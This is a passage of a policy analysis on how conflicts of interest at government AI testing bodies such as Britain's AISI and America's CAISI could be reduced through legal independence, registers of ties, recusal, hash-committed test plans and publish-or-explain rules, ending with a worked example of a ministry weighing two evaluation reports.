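|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty of independence | Withholding | No | No |
| Separation from departments that buy or invest | Leniency | No, it shares the Cabinet Office with AI adoption | Partly, because the Pentagon is separate but Commerce promotes exports |
| Public register of ties | None directly, but readers can correct for all three | None known | None known |
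| Recusal | Leniency or severity by individuals | For personal interests | For personal interests |
| Thresholds fixed before testing | Leniency and severity | Partly, in internal plans | Partly, in its choice of benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Rule to publish or explain | Withholding | None known | None known |
| Release of methods and raw results | Leniency and severity | Partly | Partly |
| Foreign observers | All three | Only in joint tests | Only in joint tests |

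"None known" means that neither the institute nor its government has announced such a safeguard. An internal rule could still exist.

### Independence in law

A law could give an institute's director a fixed term and let its staff publish without a minister's approval. The White House officials who reportedly paused CAISI's public reports in June 2026 would then have needed Congress to change the law. Britain already protects its official statistics in a similar way. Under a 2007 act, the UK Statistics Authority answers to Parliament instead of a minister.

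Independence could make it harder for an institute to get money. The latest British Budget added £500 million to a package that covers AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. An institute with no minister to argue for it might get less of such a package. A legal duty can also fail when politicians ignore its purpose. American statistical agencies already had a duty to produce objective figures when President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, within hours of a weak jobs report.

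The British government has promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The government's stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, which is different from protecting AISI from ministers. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

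The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* calls for AISI to become an independent technical body. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed making AISI an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards, but keeping it under DSIT, the department that was then promoting AI. That would give AISI more power over developers but leave the conflict of interest that comes from being part of the government.

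The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write CAISI into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June with co-sponsors from both parties, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The commerce secretary would set up the centre inside NIST within 60 days (House Science Committee, 2026). A later secretary could not simply abolish it, but it would still belong to the department that promotes American AI abroad.

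The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum that Congress provided for 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte himself called this insufficient. He proposed $100 million and no cap on how many critical technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. More money would help CAISI rely less on specialists borrowed from agencies that use the models.

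### Degrees of separation

ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for organisations that inspect products such as lifts and pressure vessels, provides a scale of separation. Its 2012 edition divides inspection bodies into three types, which the inspection-software company Cenosco summarises on its website.

| Type | Place of the inspectors | Whom they inspect for | Closest case in government AI testing |
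|---|---|---|---|
| A | A third party, outside any organisation that makes, sells, buys, owns or uses the items | Anyone | None in Britain or the United States |
| B | A separate unit of an organisation with an interest in the items | Only that organisation | The NSA's secret reviews |
| C | Part of an organisation with an interest in the items, with safeguards between inspection and other work | The organisation and outsiders | AISI and CAISI, if they documented such safeguards |

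The standard counts making, buying or using a product as an interest in it. ISO's vocabulary for this kind of work likewise defines a "third party" as someone who is independent of the supplier and has no user interest in the product. AISI and CAISI are independent of OpenAI, but their governments use OpenAI's models, so the institutes are more like a customer's inspectors than third parties.

They could argue otherwise, because the 2012 edition treats a government inspection body as a separate legal entity. AISI would therefore not fail the type A test merely because another ministry buys chatbots. It would still have to show that any manager it shares with the buyers cannot influence its results. That would be hard while the Cabinet Office runs both AISI and the adoption of AI across the civil service. It would be harder still for CAISI, since White House officials have already stopped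 its reports.

AISI fits type C better than type B. In April 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that AISI's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That role sounds like type B, but AISI also publishes reports for outsiders, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. The comparison is only an analogy, because AI testers mostly lack the agreed requirements that a lift inspector checks against.

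A relying state's foreign ministry could ask AISI and CAISI to complete and publish an analysis of risks to their impartiality. *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020), from ILAC, the international association of accreditation bodies, includes a possible format. The ministry should ask about each tie separately, because an inspection body's type will soon be less informative on its own. According to iTeh Standards' *FprEN ISO/IEC 17020*, the new edition of the standard keeps type A and replaces the other two types with "Type non-A".

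Separation mainly reduces leniency towards a government's suppliers. It can fail if the same minister still approves the institute's budget and appointments. In July 2026, the reorganisation that put AISI in the Cabinet Office also created an agency to run services such as pensions and the Government Car Service "at arm's length", according to the UK government. The government could have given AISI at least as much independence as that agency.

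### Declaring interests and stepping aside

A public register would list every tie between a government and the developers its institute tests. For purchases, it should give both the amount paid and the contract's ceiling, and name models the government gets through contractors, as the Pentagon got Claude through Palantir. It should also cover memoranda, shares, subsidies and the previous employers of senior testers. Two officials on £145,000 each, the top salary for AISI's ordinary staff, could maintain the register for £290,000 a year. For classified purchases, the government could disclose whether any exist without giving the amount or purpose.

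At present a relying state has to assemble this list from contract notices, press releases and court papers. A register would save it that work, but disclosure does not make the tester less biased and can make matters worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore demonstrated this in a 2005 experiment in which advisers who could study a jar of coins closely helped other people guess its value. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 on average when the guessers did not know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. The guessers who knew did not discount the advice enough to offset the higher suggestions. A ministry could therefore be worse off if it reads a declared interest and then trusts the report as before.

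Recusal keeps people out of decisions that their personal interests could affect. American law forbids federal employees to work on matters in which they have a personal financial interest, and British civil servants must declare theirs. These rules can keep a tester with OpenAI shares from testing an OpenAI model. They also exclude some of the institute's best-informed staff from such work, since the people who know a developer's models well have often worked for that developer.

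Recusal fails when the interest belongs to the whole government. The Cabinet Office cannot stay out of its own decisions, and a CAISI tester has no personal stake in the export programme to declare. In a letter about Matt Clifford, Chi Onwurah asked when a conflict becomes too significant for recusal, and ministers have published no clear threshold. Another case followed within weeks, on 23 September, when the government made Jade Leung both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The Taskforce may take risks more seriously with someone from AISI advising it. But if an adverse finding threatened a Taskforce project, Leung could not step aside without leaving one of the two jobs undone.

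### Rules for the tests themselves

AISI keeps its advance test plans internal, so outsiders have to take its word that nobody moved a threshold after seeing a model's score. It could prove this without revealing the plan early. Before a test, its staff would add some random characters to the plan and run the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. They would publish the fingerprint at once and the full file after the test. Anyone could then recompute the fingerprint, which would not match if even one word had changed. The random characters prevent outsiders from discovering a short plan early by trying every likely version.

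The NSA could use the same method for its secret threshold by publishing a fingerprint of it now and later letting cleared inspectors confirm that it had applied the same threshold to OpenAI and Anthropic. The method costs almost nothing. It fails if an institute registers a strict plan and a mild one and reveals whichever suits it, so each model must have only one registered plan. It also doesn't prevent an institute from setting the threshold too high from the start. Testers who find an unexpected ability may have good reason to depart from the plan, and they should be free to do so if they say so in the report.

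A publish-or-explain rule would address the withholding of test results. An institute would report on every model it had tested within, for example, 60 days of the model's release, or give a reason from a short list, such as security or an unfinished test. A missing report would then be more informative, because fewer would be missing for routine reasons. An institute could abuse the rule by citing security every time, so someone with security clearance, such as a parliamentary committee or an inspector general, would have to check a sample of the withheld results. If an institute withheld 40 results, four of them for political reasons, a random check of ten would include at least one of those four about 70% of the time.

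AISI has published unwelcome conclusions without such a rule. In a letter to Burnham, it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. It also said there was no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems. This was awkward for a government that wants more people to use AI. But AISI published the letter because the prime minister asked it to, so the letter is weak evidence that AISI is free to publish against his wishes.

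Releasing methods and raw results lets others check the details for leniency or severity. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), Canada's institute has argued for maximum transparency about a test's purpose and methods, while withholding material such as weapons data and ways around a model's protections. This is a sensible balance. Several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, so they could rerun a released test on downloadable models with little extra work. However, developers may train on published tasks, and someone has to remove dangerous details from thousands of pages of transcripts. The safeguard fails if the institute chooses which transcripts to release, or if no one abroad has the staff to read them.

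Foreign observers could see what a published report leaves out, such as how many hours the testers spent and which sentences a developer asked them to change. AISI and CAISI have tested models together, but a more useful observer would come from a country with no large AI company, such as Kenya, which belongs to the international network of government testing bodies. Developers would worry about leaks, and the NSA would not admit a Kenyan official to a classified test. Even at an unclassified test, the observer would see only the sessions the hosts chose, and might have to sign a confidentiality agreement that prevented public criticism.

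### Whom the other proposals cover

Most current proposals aim to protect testers from developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of private and non-profit evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party tests. Averi, a non-profit organisation founded by former OpenAI staff, promotes eight principles for auditing AI, including independence and access to information, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is judging. All three are useful for private evaluators, but none is designed for a tester whose own government is the customer. A common fund would not help AISI, which gets no money from developers.

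The developers' own guidance is weaker. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that outside assessments can add "robust methodological independence", but it describes how its members use them "where appropriate", which the members decide for themselves.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include Britain and the United States, issued a best-practice document about third-party evaluators in July. That document would be a good place for members to state how they separate their own institutes from the government bodies that buy from or invest in AI firms. A relying state in the network, such as Singapore or Australia, could propose adding this.

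Proposed laws concentrate on the companies too. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, has a section on CAISI, but the draft's main check is a twice-yearly audit of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Such a regulator would have weaker ties to the Pentagon and the exports programme but closer ties to the developers, which are also a conflict of interest.

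In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new oversight body to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants independent verification of safety claims, along with a legal power to obtain models. Neither proposal would by itself make AISI independent of the Cabinet Office.

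Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027, gives relying states their best chance to secure these safeguards. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), one of the compact's four principles is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, and AISI will publish draft international standards for discussion. As described so far, the checks apply to developers. But Britain needs other governments to sign, which gives them bargaining power they usually lack. Brazil or Indonesia could agree to sign only if every government institute whose results other states would be expected to trust under the compact has a register of ties and a rule to publish or explain.

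### What full separation would cost

Critics of full separation can point to September 2026, when AISI needed ministers' help to regain access to American models. Without such help, fully separate testers might be impartial but able to test only older models. An institute outside government could also lose some of the intelligence officers who now work for AISI, and the classified knowledge it needs to judge whether a model could help with weapons.

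This is a strong argument against moving every tester out of government, but a much weaker one against the other safeguards. A register of ties would not reduce AISI's access to models, and fingerprints reveal no secrets. Testers have no need to attend investment talks, so recusal would not hinder their work. A rule to publish or explain might make some developers more reluctant to share models, but a fixed delay would give them time to repair faults, and customers would have some reason to doubt a developer that refused every such agreement.

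An institute could still release its methods with the weapons material removed. Foreign observers could attend tests of models already on sale, though probably not classified tests. A legal duty of independence could still work if it applied to the decision to publish. AISI's staff could remain in the Cabinet Office with their clearances and contacts, while a board that answers to Parliament decided what to release and when. Ministers could still punish the institute through its budget unless someone stopped them, and the board could publish only what the testers had looked for and written down.

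A legal power to demand models would make further separation easier, because AISI would need fewer favours from ministers and companies. But the power would work poorly against an American company willing to delay its British launch.

### A ministry checks two documents

Suppose the energy ministry of a small country must advise its power companies in December 2026. It cannot test models and has two documents. One is AISI's report that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated network in all 12 attempts. The other, which is plausible but invented for this example, is a statement from the US government that its experts have reviewed a new American model and that it "raised no concern".

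| Question | AISI's report | The US statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who has which tie? | Britain has a memorandum with OpenAI and hopes for its data centres, and AISI needs its permission to test | The US government buys from most leading developers and promotes their exports, and the NSA may want to use the model |
| What is public? | The number of attempts, the test conditions and a set-up error that helped the model | The conclusion |
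| Is the finding against the tester's interest? | Partly, because it is alarming news about a partner but may help OpenAI sell to security customers | No, because reassurance suits the buyer and the exporter |
| What use can it bear? | A decision to strengthen defences | No decision to relax them |

The ministry can act on AISI's warning even if it doubts the report, because the precaution is cheap compared with the damage. Suppose a review of the grid's defences costs €2 million, a successful attack would cost €100 million, and the review would make such an attack five percentage points less likely if the danger is real. The review then saves an expected €5 million if AISI is right, so it is worth paying for if the ministry puts the chance of that above 40%. In the earlier arithmetic, the chance that an adverse report was correct exceeded 40% both for an honest tester (79%) and for one that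 turned a fifth of its clean results into warnings (58%).

In our judgement, the report is a credible warning about what the model can do, and the power companies should start the review now. The ministry should not use the report for much else. AISI had switched off OpenAI's protections and the network had no active defenders, so the result does not show what a customer could do with the ordinary product or how a power company with active defenders would fare.

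The US statement would have to support a riskier decision, such as letting the new model help run the grid. Suppose the ministry will allow this only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 10%. With the same illustrative figures as before, a test that catches 90% of dangerous models meets that standard as long as the tester turns no more than about 15% of its adverse findings into clean reports. But the ministry does not know what share of dangerous models the test catches. If it catches only half, a clean report from a completely honest tester still leaves a 19% chance that the model is dangerous. Missing information about the test method can therefore matter more than the tester's bias.

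The statement may also cover the wrong risks, because the NSA's benchmark covers only hacking, while a grid operator needs to know whether the model makes mistakes or is easy to hijack. The ministry could ask Washington which version the experts tested, for which dangers and against what threshold. It could also ask the developer for the full results as a condition of buying the model, and take up Burnham's offer by asking AISI for a second opinion. Until one of them answers, the ministry should conclude that the statement is too weak to support the decision and that the power companies should treat the model as untested.
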